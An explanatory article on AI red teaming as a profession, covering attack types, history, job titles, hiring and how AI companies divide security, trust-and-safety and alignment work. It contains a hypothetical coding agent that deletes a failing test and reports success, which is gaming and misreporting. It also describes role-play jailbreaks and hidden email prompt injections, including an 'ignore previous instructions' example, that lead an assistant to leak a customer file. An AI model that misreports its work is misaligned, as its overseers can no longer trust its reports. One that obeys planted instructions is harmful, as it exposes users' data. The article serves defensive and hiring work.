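# AI security jobs and the AI red-teaming profession

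## What AI red teaming is and how it became a job

AI red teaming is attacking or provoking an artificial intelligence system, with permission, to find security faults and harmful behaviour. AI laboratories, software companies and governments pay people to do it, some as permanent staff and some by the project. The name comes from military exercises by way of computer security, where a red team plays the attacker and a blue team defends. People in a closely related job, machine learning security, protect models, their training data and the software around them from attack.

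### Models, prompts and agents

A model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. In training, an algorithm works through many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit. A spam filter is an older, predictive kind of model that takes in an email and outputs a label. Engineers call models that sort things this way classifiers. Generative models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, produce new text, images or sound.

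A prompt is the text a person gives a language model. A company that builds a product on the model usually puts its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words, and the software may add documents or web pages it has looked up. The model receives all of this as one stream of text.

An agent is software that runs a model in a loop. It prompts the model, treats the output as a choice of tool, such as a web browser or a command line, runs that tool, and puts the result into the next prompt. When an agent goes wrong, it may send an email or delete a file, rather than just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

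### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled a standard catalogue of the attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attack with the longest research history is evasion, in which someone alters an input so that a classifier gets it wrong, often while a person would still get it right. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs, and a face recognition system by wearing specially printed spectacle frames. An attacker with full access to a model can calculate which small changes push it towards the wrong answer. Other attackers can submit variations and watch the results, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 tries with recent methods.

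Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. In 2008 researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on these messages began marking ordinary mail as spam. In a subtler version, the attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small patch to some training images and giving them a false label. The finished model then applies that label to any picture with the patch. Vassilev and colleagues count Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in real time, as the first real-world case of poisoning. Microsoft took it down in 2016 after less than a day.

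In an extraction attack, an attacker questions a model to recover what its owner meant to keep private. The target may be the model itself, since an attacker with enough answers can sometimes build a rough equivalent. Attackers can also recover training data. Researchers have given language models one sentence from a *New York Times* article and got back more fragments of the article. System prompts can be extracted too. In some tests, a handful of stock requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of them.

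A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Suppose a developer instructs an AI homework tutor never to give the final answer, and a pupil asks it to play a forgetful teacher reading the answer key aloud. The pupil's request is a jailbreak if the tutor complies. Role-play like this pits the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Other jailbreaks put the request in a form the model can understand but its safety training never covered, such as Morse code or a less common language.

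Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. In direct injection, the user types the instructions. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to write a limerick about the manager by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. A message can be both a direct injection and a jailbreak, because "injection" refers to the method and "jailbreak" to the aim of getting past a restriction.

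In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the user is often the victim. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical scammer who emails someone whose AI assistant summarises incoming mail. The email contains hidden text instructing the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that a visitor types into a website is run as a database command. The risk is greater with an agent, because the hidden text can trigger actions as well as words.

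### Two meanings of the term

People use "AI red teaming" for two different activities. In the security sense, a tester plays an adversary and tries to break a system, for instance by stealing the model or extracting private data. In the safety sense, a tester looks for harmful output or behaviour, and there may be no adversary. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes workers who do each. Some search for bugs and security risks, while others provoke a system into producing, for example, racist or sexist content so that ordinary users will see less of it.

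In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, thought the safety sense of "red teaming" was crowding out the security sense. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts consider coaxing a chatbot into bad behaviour closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming in the security sense. The safety sense also leaves out every AI system that does not take prompts. These are fair complaints about the word, but they don't show that the testing is any less useful.

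People in the field still disagree about whether AI red teaming has to be adversarial. Most of the academics, officials and company staff at a meeting CSET held in December 2024 agreed that it involves adversarial methods. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that some practitioners and researchers think it doesn't have to, because the term now covers safety testing as well. Microsoft's team follows the broader definition in practice. Its testers have played scammers, but also a bereaved or suicidal person looking for help from a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when a determined attacker extracts it. That seems right, and it is a good reason for one team to look for both kinds of failure.

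NIST's definition falls between the two senses, mostly because it is vague. Its glossary describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often done under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. "Vulnerabilities" is a security term, but "flaws" can cover almost anything else, and the definition doesn't mention an attacker. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reproduces, began its definition with the same sentence but added that dedicated red teams would "adopt adversarial methods" to find problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs. The order thus combined the methods of security testers with the targets of safety testers. The government has since rescinded it.

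Under NIST's wording, a company can truthfully claim "we red-team our models" in a job advert or product announcement even if nobody has tried to steal anything, or if nobody has checked for harmful content.

### How it differs from a penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within an agreed scope and time, to find exploitable weaknesses. An AI red-team exercise can look similar, but its results are harder to repeat. In conventional testing the same input generally gives the same output, according to Microsoft's 2023 account of its team's work. A generative model's output is partly random, so a prompt that fails the first time may succeed on the fifth. A single success shows that a fault exists, but not how often it will occur. To check an image generator for gender stereotypes, Microsoft's testers sent each of their prompts about secretaries and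 bosses 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

AI products also change faster than ordinary software, in Microsoft's experience. Developers rewrite system prompts in response to feedback and replace the underlying model with each release, so last quarter's findings may describe a system that no longer exists. CSET calls a red-team result a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. Red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it has none. The same is true of penetration testing, though buyers of both services tend to forget it.

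Flaws in AI models also tend to be harder to fix than conventional security faults, which a programmer can often fix with a small change to the code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have spent over a decade studying altered images that fool classifiers and have made little progress against them. This is partly because nobody has mathematical security proofs for today's machine learning algorithms like those cryptographers can offer for some ciphers. Defenders adopt what seems to work, and then someone breaks it. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group that got around 13 published defences. On prompt injection, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text may output anything. An AI red team is therefore likely to recommend layers of protection, such as filters on inputs and outputs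 or tighter limits on what an agent may access, whereas a penetration tester would often recommend a patch.

AI and conventional systems differ here in degree, because some conventional flaws can't be properly patched either. Sinha and colleagues give two examples: Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and weaknesses in the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks. Security professionals manage both by blocking known exploits and making attacks harder to carry out.

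Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that AI red teaming should develop within cybersecurity, which has already absorbed cloud computing and internet-connected devices. Attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it counts as AI. Sinha and colleagues also set out the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software. Supporters of that view want separate centres for reporting AI faults, and worry that cybersecurity would force the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

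Sinha and colleagues argue that AI and cyber red teamers barely interact, citing a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the preliminary steps that are routine in security testing, such as agreeing the terms of the engagement or scanning the target. This gap in the published research is striking, but it may not reflect practice, because companies publish little about their own testing. Microsoft's team, at least, does both kinds of testing. In one AI video product, its testers found a conventional web security flaw that didn't involve AI, an out-of-date component that could have let a malicious upload reach internal systems.

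### From war games to company teams

Accounts of where red teams began don't quite agree. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), they go back to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and traces the colour to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for similar work. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up units to challenge the prevailing view inside their own institutions.

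Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost that last purpose. They think a proper red team would ask at the start whether a project needs AI at all, whereas most teams today test systems that are already built. They have a point about the military tradition, but AI developers took the term from cybersecurity, where breaking into finished systems was always much of the job.

Meanwhile, academics were working out how to attack models, mostly without calling it red teaming. Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest known work on evasion to 1988. In 2004, two groups showed how to get messages past simple spam filters. In 2013, two more groups independently found an efficient way to calculate misleading inputs, including for the neural networks that were then transforming image recognition. The field became much larger after that, but its methods were often more complex than those of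 real attackers. When researchers examined 100 phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector, they found cropping, masking and blurring, but no sign of the optimisation techniques common in academic papers.

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, under Ram Shankar Siva Kumar. At first the team looked for conventional security faults and for evasion attacks on older kinds of models. In 2020 it worked with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and others on a public framework of attacks on machine learning, and released a tool for automating some of them. Most of its work was still application security in 2021. The team is the best documented of the early ones, largely because its own staff have written so much about it. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, warn that what little the public knows about AI red teaming has come from the industry's promotional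 material.

The job changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Millions of people could now try to make a model misbehave, and many posted the results. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes technology companies forming internal safety and red-teaming groups over the same period. Before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, dozens of its security and responsible-AI specialists spent hundreds of hours probing it. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it that March. Anthropic had by then tried cheaper labour, asking several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". In August 2023, thousands of people attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacker conference, and by October 2024 Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 generative AI products.

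Gillespie and colleagues attribute how quickly this happened to money and regulation as much as conscience, since business customers wanted chatbots that behaved predictably and governments were starting to ask about testing. Companies staffed the work with whoever was available. Some people belonged to dedicated red teams, while others worked in responsible-AI groups, legal and compliance departments, or trust and safety, the part of a company that writes and enforces its rules on abuse and harmful content.

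## Deciding which roles to create and what to call them

An employer that needs people to secure its AI systems and test them by attacking them can create a new job, add duties to an existing one or hire an outside firm. Most seem to start by adding duties. The best recent evidence is a careers guide from the SANS Institute (2026), a company that sells security training. In September 2026, its staff screened 10,643 job postings from employers' career sites and public applicant-tracking systems. They read the posting of each employer named in the guide and sorted the work into ten roles.

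Four of the ten roles have their own titles in job postings: AI/ML Security Engineer, AI Red Team Engineer, AI Governance and Security Risk Lead, and AI Security Architect. Five more are existing security jobs, such as penetration tester, incident responder and security operations analyst (who watches a company's systems for signs of attack), with AI duties added to the posting. The tenth is real work for which, according to SANS, no employer has a title yet.

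The figure of 10,643 is the number of postings SANS screened, not the number of AI security jobs, which *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) puts in the hundreds. Postings also miss any company that has a tester it already employs test its new chatbot, so the guide may well understate how much of the work goes to existing staff.

SANS has an interest in finding that most AI security work extends an existing job, because it sells the training for that extension. Beside each role it prints the matching SANS course and certification, and a one-page chart shows readers which courses they need to move from their current job. The finding is still believable, because SANS names employers and anyone can look them up. The company's earlier effort was much looser. *AI Cybersecurity Careers* (Lee, 2025) also printed SANS courses beside a list of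 "emerging" roles. One title from Lee, SANS's chief AI officer, was "AI Incident Response Orchestrator", whose holder would direct "agent-to-agent combat" (Lee, *AI Incident Response Orchestrator*). An employer who advertised under that title would have trouble finding applicants, since nobody searches for it.

SC Media reports that 72% of organisations in a SANS survey had created or filled new AI-related security roles, most often "AI/ML security specialist" (34%), "AI security engineer" (32%) and "AI governance analyst" (30%). This may not contradict the guide, because some respondents may have counted an old post with a new title as a new role. The titles haven't settled, so an employer has to define the work before choosing one.

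### What the four titled jobs involve

The AI/ML security engineer builds and maintains defences, mostly as code and configuration. CyberSecurityJobsite's *AI security jobs*, a job board's careers page, describes the job as securing AI systems throughout their life, from the training data to the software that deploys the model. The job is likely to be narrower in a company that buys its models. There, the engineer might remove permissions an agent doesn't need, check which documents a chatbot can retrieve, and fix gaps in the logs of what the agent did.

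The AI red team engineer attacks those same systems. The engineer might start the week with a target and a goal, such as getting a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, then try attacks by hand and write scripts to repeat and vary the promising ones. The employer should get a report that lets someone else reproduce the attacks that worked, and preferably a saved test that developers can rerun after the fix. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, a posting for a tester of models' hacking abilities, includes the harder duty of separating mere breaches of policy from behaviour that creates real danger. This requires judging how reliable the behaviour is and whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

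The governance and security risk lead keeps track of which AI systems the organisation runs, what could go wrong with each and who has accepted the risk. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* describes a similar role at the US Defense Department, whose tasks include keeping documentation of AI design up to date, dealing with privacy concerns, reporting the results of risk assessments and finding ways for users and developers to raise concerns. The lead spends much of the week in meetings and following up with people, and produces an inventory, a set of risk assessments and a record of decisions with a name against each.

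The AI security architect works earlier than the others, before anyone has built much. According to CyberSecurityJobsite, the architect designs infrastructure that connects AI systems safely with cloud platforms, applications and a company's other systems. For example, the architect might review two teams' plans and rule that no agent that reads outside email may also send money. Many teams can reuse these designs and standards, so the job makes most sense where many teams are building. In a smaller organisation, the engineer or the existing security architect can do it.

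### Work roles and competency areas

Public bodies and their contractors often have to tie a job to an official framework. The main civilian one in the United States is the NICE Framework, NIST's common vocabulary for cybersecurity work. It separates work roles from competency areas, which job adverts tend to mix up. A work role is a grouping of work for which a person or team is responsible, while a job is a particular post that an employer creates, according to a summary of NIST's definitions by Penligent, a security vendor. NIST (2024) describes a competency area as a cluster of knowledge and skill statements about one domain, which can apply across many work roles. It contains no tasks. For example, paramedic is a work role, and first aid is roughly a competency area.

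AI Security (NF-COM-002) is a competency area. In December 2025, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements to it and changed its description. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reproduces the previous description, which covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it, and countering malicious AI or malicious users. The new description is much milder. It covers understanding AI systems and using them "in a secure manner", so an employer who copied it into an advert for a red teamer would be describing a careful user of AI.

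In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel of the NICE programme also describes plans to add AI-related tasks to existing work roles and to new ones, after public comment. But the only work role NIST revised in version 2.1.0 of the NICE Framework was Cybercrime Investigation. *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, a reference sheet on the next version, lists seven work roles in the Protection and Defense category, and none is specific to AI. Vulnerability Analysis is probably the closest to red teaming.

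The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War (DoW), has gone further with AI. DoW CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework* has 74 work roles, and AFCEA (2026), a military communications association, lists 11 of them under data and AI. They include an AI/ML Specialist, an AI Adoption Specialist and an AI Innovation Leader, but no AI red teamer. The closest is the AI Test and Evaluation Specialist, code 672. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* defines the job as testing AI so that it is and remains "robust, resilient, responsible, secure, and trustworthy", and reporting concerns to leadership. The tasks include writing test plans and deciding how much assurance the results give. A red teamer could fit that definition, but it doesn't require any experience of attempting attacks.

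Neither framework seems to have a work role for an AI red teamer yet. A defence employer can classify the post under code 672 and write the attack duties itself. Private employers can ignore the codes, but the distinction between tasks and competencies is still useful. Attacking the chatbot is a task that someone must be responsible for. Knowing about prompt injection is a competency that developers, analysts and auditors may all need, and it doesn't require a separate job.

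### One title, several jobs

The term "red team" in a job posting does little to identify the work involved. In 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used it in postings for at least two different professions.

Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is an offensive security job that also covers abuse. The engineer attacks Anthropic's products as a criminal would, using payment fraud and coordinated manipulation of accounts as well as technical faults, and carries attacks through from first access to final goal. Applicants need experience in penetration testing, red teaming or application security, experience in jailbreaking models, and a public body of work, such as blog posts or disclosed bug bounty reports. Anthropic lists the job under trust and safety.

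Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* is in the company's policy organisation instead. This engineer builds autonomous agents that demonstrate what a hostile AI might do, builds defensive agents to counter them, and may connect Claude to robots. Anthropic looks for strong Python programming and experience with agents but doesn't ask for penetration testing, so an applicant who is excellent at one of these jobs could be unqualified for the other.

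The UK government's AI Security Institute uses "red team" for a research group. In *Misuse Red Team*, a posting that closed on 30 September 2026, the institute advertised for people to attack the safeguards of frontier models and pass the findings to developers and officials. Projects might include automating attacks, or planting backdoors in training data to see which defences work. The institute wanted hands-on research experience with language models and a record of peer-reviewed publications, and it treated red-teaming experience as a bonus. The posting also explains the difference between two roles, which many employers leave vague. Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while research engineers build the systems needed to run the experiments at scale. Staff can move between the two roles. The misuse group is one of three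 in the institute's red team. *Expression of Interest- Red Team* describes another, the alignment group, which studies models that may deceive their developers or escape their control.

The testing contractor 10a Labs uses similar titles for two very different jobs. Its *AI Red Teamer* mostly writes. The work involves composing jailbreaks, escalating conversations in several languages, sorting through the outputs and writing short reports. Basic Python is enough, and a degree in linguistics or international studies is as acceptable as one in computer science. Its *AI Red Teamer, Cyber* is a penetration tester. That job requires Linux and tools such as Burp Suite, for probing websites, and Metasploit, for running exploits, while experience of testing AI is preferred but not required.

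Horizon3.ai's *Staff Attack Engineer, AI/LLM* (2026) describes an engineer who finds ways to break agents and turns them into automated attacks inside the security vendor's penetration-testing product. "This is not consulting or manual pentesting", the company says. The attacks run unattended in customers' systems, so they have to be safe and reliable, and Horizon3.ai expects expert programming. Its *Principal Attack Engineer, AI/LLM* (2026), from October, is a more senior version of the role that also involves setting a product roadmap and mentoring senior engineers.

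Even jobs with identical titles can involve different work. HiddenLayer's *AI Red Teamer* carries out end-to-end penetration tests of AI systems, including evasion and poisoning attacks on predictive models. July AI's *AI Red Teamer* is a four-to-eight-week contract for writers and storytellers, who write conversations that might trick a model. Pay also varies widely. Both kinds of work can be worth paying for, but a manager learns almost nothing from seeing "AI Red Teamer" on a CV and should ask to see what the person delivered.

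A job title that names the work will attract better-matched applicants than one that names the field. Examples include "penetration tester, AI systems", "research engineer, model safeguards" and "adversarial prompt writer". Fewer people search for these phrases, so an employer can put the actual profession in the title and "AI red team" in the first line of the advert.

### A bank with two systems

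Suppose a bank runs a customer chatbot and an internal coding agent. The chatbot answers questions and can look up a logged-in customer's balance. The coding agent reads the bank's source code, runs commands and proposes changes for a developer to approve. The bank bought both models and doesn't train them.

The bank should work out what each system can read, what it can do and who it could hurt before choosing job titles. The chatbot might reveal one customer's data to another, invent a fee, or give terrible advice to a customer in financial distress. A fraudster might use it to learn how the bank checks identity. The most likely serious attack on the coding agent is indirect prompt injection. Someone plants an instruction in a public software package, and the agent reads it while helping a developer, then copies passwords out of the bank or adds a vulnerability to the code.

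Each of these risks creates recurring work. The bank can list that work and estimate how many days a year it takes before deciding who should do it. The figures here are illustrative and assume a bank with an ordinary security department.

| Work | Days a year | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict what the coding agent can reach and isolate the machines it runs on | 90 | New AI security engineer |
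| Maintain the chatbot's access limits, filters and logs | 60 | New AI security engineer |
| Rerun saved attacks after each change of model or system prompt | 50 | New AI security engineer |
| Review designs before developers build | 15 | Existing security architect |
| Test the chatbot's website and login for ordinary flaws | 15 | Existing penetration testers |
| Handle alerts from both systems | 30 | Existing security operations analysts |
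| Keep the inventory, assess risks and report to management | 40 | Existing risk staff |
| Judge whether answers about money are wrong or harmful | 25 | Existing compliance staff |
| Attack both systems as an outsider would | 50 | Testing firm |

The work at the top of the table comes to 200 days, close to a full working year of about 220. It recurs every week and depends on knowing the bank's systems, so it justifies one permanent hire. Another 125 days go to five groups that already do much the same work for other software. The bank needs to name one person who can refuse to let a system go live, but it doesn't need a governance lead for 40 days of work.

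That leaves 50 days of determined attack, less than a quarter of a full-time job. A full-time red teamer would run out of targets, start building defences, and end up testing their own work. An outside firm avoids these problems but starts with no knowledge of the bank. At 25 days each, nine systems would keep one attacker busy all year, so the bank should consider hiring its own red teamer once it has about that many.

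The estimates affect whether the bank needs to hire. If the agent's supplier already isolates it well, the 90 days might shrink to 45, and the bank could perhaps divide the remaining 155 days among its application security staff and hire nobody. The bank would be sensible to buy one test of each system before settling the numbers, because the results show how much there is to fix.

Some work doesn't belong on the list. The bank doesn't train models, so it doesn't need a researcher who studies poisoned training data. It also doesn't have to find every flaw in the coding agent itself, because suppliers employ people to do that. For example, OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* role consists mostly of continuously testing products such as Codex, its coding agent. The bank should ask its supplier for evidence of such testing and spend its own time on what the supplier can't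 see, such as which code the agent may open and whose passwords are on the same machine.

The bank should also tell the testing firm that it is buying two kinds of work. Testing the chatbot requires people who can write persuasively in the customers' languages and imitate someone in distress. For the coding agent, the firm needs a penetration tester who can plant an instruction in a software package and use it to reach the passwords. Since 10a Labs recruits separately for these skills, the bank has good reason to ask any firm who will do each part.

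### Writing the advert

The most common mistake in a job posting is probably to ask for the skills of several professions at once. The AI Security Institute wanted a publication record, Anthropic wants a record of disclosed faults, and 10a Labs requires a second language. Each requirement is reasonable on its own, but if a bank asked for all three, hardly anyone would qualify, and most of those who did would have no reason to work there.

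OpenAI's Red Team Specialist job spans cybersecurity and model evaluation, and the posting handles this breadth well by asking for substantial depth in one field and enough knowledge of the other to work with colleagues who specialize in it. The AI Security Institute similarly tells applicants that its list gives examples of useful experience and that it doesn't expect one person to have all of it. Such assurances make no difference if the people screening applications treat every item as compulsory.

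A broad role can make sense when all the work goes into one product. Horizon3.ai, for example, asks its attack engineers for penetration testing, expert programming and experience of building with language models. Evolve Security's *Senior Application Security Tester & AI Red Team Subject Matter Expert* is riskier because the role "wears two hats", as the firm puts it. Its holder tests the most complex client applications and also builds and represents the firm's whole AI red-team practice. A small consultancy may have to combine these jobs. But client deadlines are fixed and building a practice can be postponed, so the firm would do well to reserve days for it in advance.

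Another mistake is to copy a frontier laboratory's job advert. The laboratories test models before release and can change how they are trained. A company that rents a model over the internet can do neither, and a researcher it hires with such an advert may soon be bored. Some employers also make the mistake of hiring someone to attack their systems before they have anyone to fix the flaws that person finds. Someone does have to look for flaws before anyone knows what to fix, but a few weeks of contract testing is enough for a first look, and the permanent salary is better spent on the person who does the fixing.

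The bank's advert can therefore be short, with the title "AI security engineer". The first lines name the chatbot and the coding agent, because a good applicant will want to know what they would be protecting. The advert then lists the results the bank expects in the first six months: an agent that can reach only the code and passwords it needs, logs that an analyst can use, and a set of saved attacks that runs before every release. The bank should require solid experience in either application security or building software on language models, and a working knowledge of the other. It need not ask for penetration testing certificates, research papers or a third language.

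## Dividing responsibility among security, trust-and-safety and alignment teams

At a large AI developer, a red teamer's findings can go to the security, trust-and-safety or alignment team, and each has a different idea of what counts as a fault.

The security team protects the company's computers, data and models from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks a security problem down into an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. A security team that can't find all three in a report may well close it.

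Trust-and-safety teams protect users and the people they deal with, mostly from other users. They count any violation of the company's rules, such as those on fraud, harassment and self-harm, as a failure. If a chatbot writes a threatening letter for a landlord, that is a trust-and-safety problem even though nobody broke into a system.

The alignment team deals with harm that comes from the model's own behaviour, which can happen without anyone hostile being involved. Suppose a coding agent can't get a program to pass a test, so it deletes the test and reports success. The agent did something its developers didn't intend and misreported it, although it leaked no data and wrote nothing offensive.

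Few smaller companies have all three teams. Compliance or customer service staff often do the trust-and-safety work, and a company that rents its model from a supplier depends on that supplier for alignment.

### One email, three faults

Suppose a sales manager asks an AI assistant to handle the morning's email. The assistant can read her inbox, open the company's shared files and send messages. One email, from a stranger, contains instructions in white text on a white background. The assistant follows them, sending the latest customer file to an outside address and answering the next complaint with insults.

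The security team handles the flaw that let a stranger's text trigger an action. Since nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions, the best fix is to limit what a hijacked assistant can do. Product engineers might require the manager's approval before any file leaves the company. The security team also has to work out whose data the stranger now has and tell the company's lawyers.

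The trust-and-safety team handles the insulting reply, which would be a fault even if the manager had asked for it. The team defines what counts as abuse in a business email, and engineers add a filter that checks outgoing text against that definition.

The alignment team is responsible for how readily the model obeys instructions. The model treated a sentence in a stranger's email as though the manager had typed it. Researchers can train the model to give such text less authority, then measure how often it still complies. If the company uses a supplier's model, it has to report the fault to the supplier and may wait months for a better version.

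| What needs settling | Owner | Who makes the change | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text could make the assistant send files | Security | Product engineers | Require approval for outside recipients and limit which files the assistant can open |
| The assistant sent an insulting reply | Trust and safety | Product engineers, following trust and safety's rules | Filter outgoing text |
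| The model obeyed instructions inside an email | Alignment, often at the supplier | Researchers who train the model | Retrain it and measure how often it still obeys |
| Whether to switch the assistant back on | One named executive | Product engineers, on the executive's decision | Restore reading and drafting first, and sending later |

The company needs all of these fixes, but the security team's should come first. An abuse filter would have stopped the insults but not the customer file, because a list of customers isn't abusive. If retraining cut the share of planted instructions that the model obeys from 20% to 2%, an attacker who sent 50 such emails would still have about a 64% chance that at least one worked, assuming each attempt is independent. The approval step works however the model behaves, provided the manager reads what she approves.

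The decision to switch the assistant back on should belong to one executive who hears from all three teams and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. If each team signs off only on its own part, each may assume that another has dealt with the leak.

### How large developers arrange it

Microsoft's central AI Red Team tests products from across the company. A central team can apply what it learns from one product to the next, and it doesn't report to the managers whose launches it might delay. But it can't know every language and region where Microsoft sells. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a partial remedy, the External Red Team Alliance, through which Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts.

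Anthropic spreads the work more widely. Its Frontier Red Team studies what the most capable models can do and what that means for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. According to its web page, *Frontier Red Team*, the team aims to turn technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in government and industry. Some of its recent work is defensive, including a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. In a recruitment post, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, team member Heaton (2025) wrote that the team was part of both the policy and the research organisations.

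Someone who reported the hijacked email assistant to "Anthropic's red team" could reach people whose main job is to warn governments about future models. Other Anthropic teams do work closer to this incident. The Alignment team studies the risks of models and how to keep future ones honest and harmless. *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team* describes a group that works on risks after a model's release, developing classifiers that detect misuse and looking for new jailbreaks, partly with automated red teaming. Anthropic's older statement *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* lists Security, Trust & Safety and Alignment as separate teams.

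OpenAI also separates the functions, and has published more about how it coordinates them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, names a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness and a Chief Information Security Officer among those who may propose changes to it. The company has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and the email incident would probably trigger both. The framework uses "red teaming" to mean both a check on the company's own defences, under security, and experts probing what a model can do, under risk assessment.

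OpenAI has a separate process for alignment faults. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses them, and was published with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The company's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and "adversarial auditing", in which testers deliberately stress a model's alignment. Adversarial auditing is red teaming under another name, so a job-seeker who searches only for "red team" would miss it.

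### What bug bounties accept

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of faults, so its rules show which faults a company thinks it can fix one at a time. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March to complement its Security Bug Bounty. The teams behind the two programmes sort reports together and may move a report from one programme to the other, depending on which team is responsible for the problem.

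The security programme handles reports of users reaching data or features beyond their permissions. The safety programme covers prompt injections that hijack someone's agent and leak their information, even though these look like ordinary security faults. An attack that stole a customer file this way would qualify if it worked at least half the time.

That threshold makes reports easier to check but also excludes attacks worth worrying about. An injection that works one time in five falls well short of it, yet an attacker who sends it in ten emails would succeed at least once about 89% of the time.

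OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model use rude language, but the company runs private campaigns for some kinds. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from researchers with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. The challenge was to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions on dangerous biology and chemistry.

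The policy is sensible because anyone can produce a rude chatbot reply, and fixing one usually leaves thousands of similar ones possible. However, a company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty needs another way to hear about them, and researchers whose findings don't involve biology may conclude that nobody is interested.

### One discipline or two

These arrangements reflect a dispute over whether AI safety and AI security are separate disciplines. Lin and colleagues argue that they are, because safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack.

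Their best argument compares random noise with deliberate tampering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. The method fails against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match. To detect this, Alice and Bob need a code calculated with a secret key. Noise and Eve can do identical damage, but a defence against one may be useless against the other.

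Testing a model on thousands of typical requests gives a fair estimate of how often it will go wrong by accident, but is a poor guide to how it will hold up against someone looking for the one request that works. The email assistant's 2% failure rate might be tolerable for accidents, but it is poor protection against an attacker who can try 50 times.

Safety and security work also require different skills. *Building Trust* (2024) connects safety problems with philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, and security problems with cryptography, network security and access control. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says that using a security term for tests of harmful output can give buyers a false sense of assurance.

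The case for treating security and safety as a single discipline is that real failures often involve both. Lin and colleagues themselves give the example of a hijacked car that crashes, where a security fault becomes a safety one, and point out that fixing one kind of fault can create the other. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) traces much of the division to the separate histories of two research communities whose problems often overlap. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which draws on work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, defines the two separately and then analyses security failures by the harm they do to users. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats them as complementary parts of one framework, though Cisco sells security products and gains if customers see AI safety as part of the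 same purchase.

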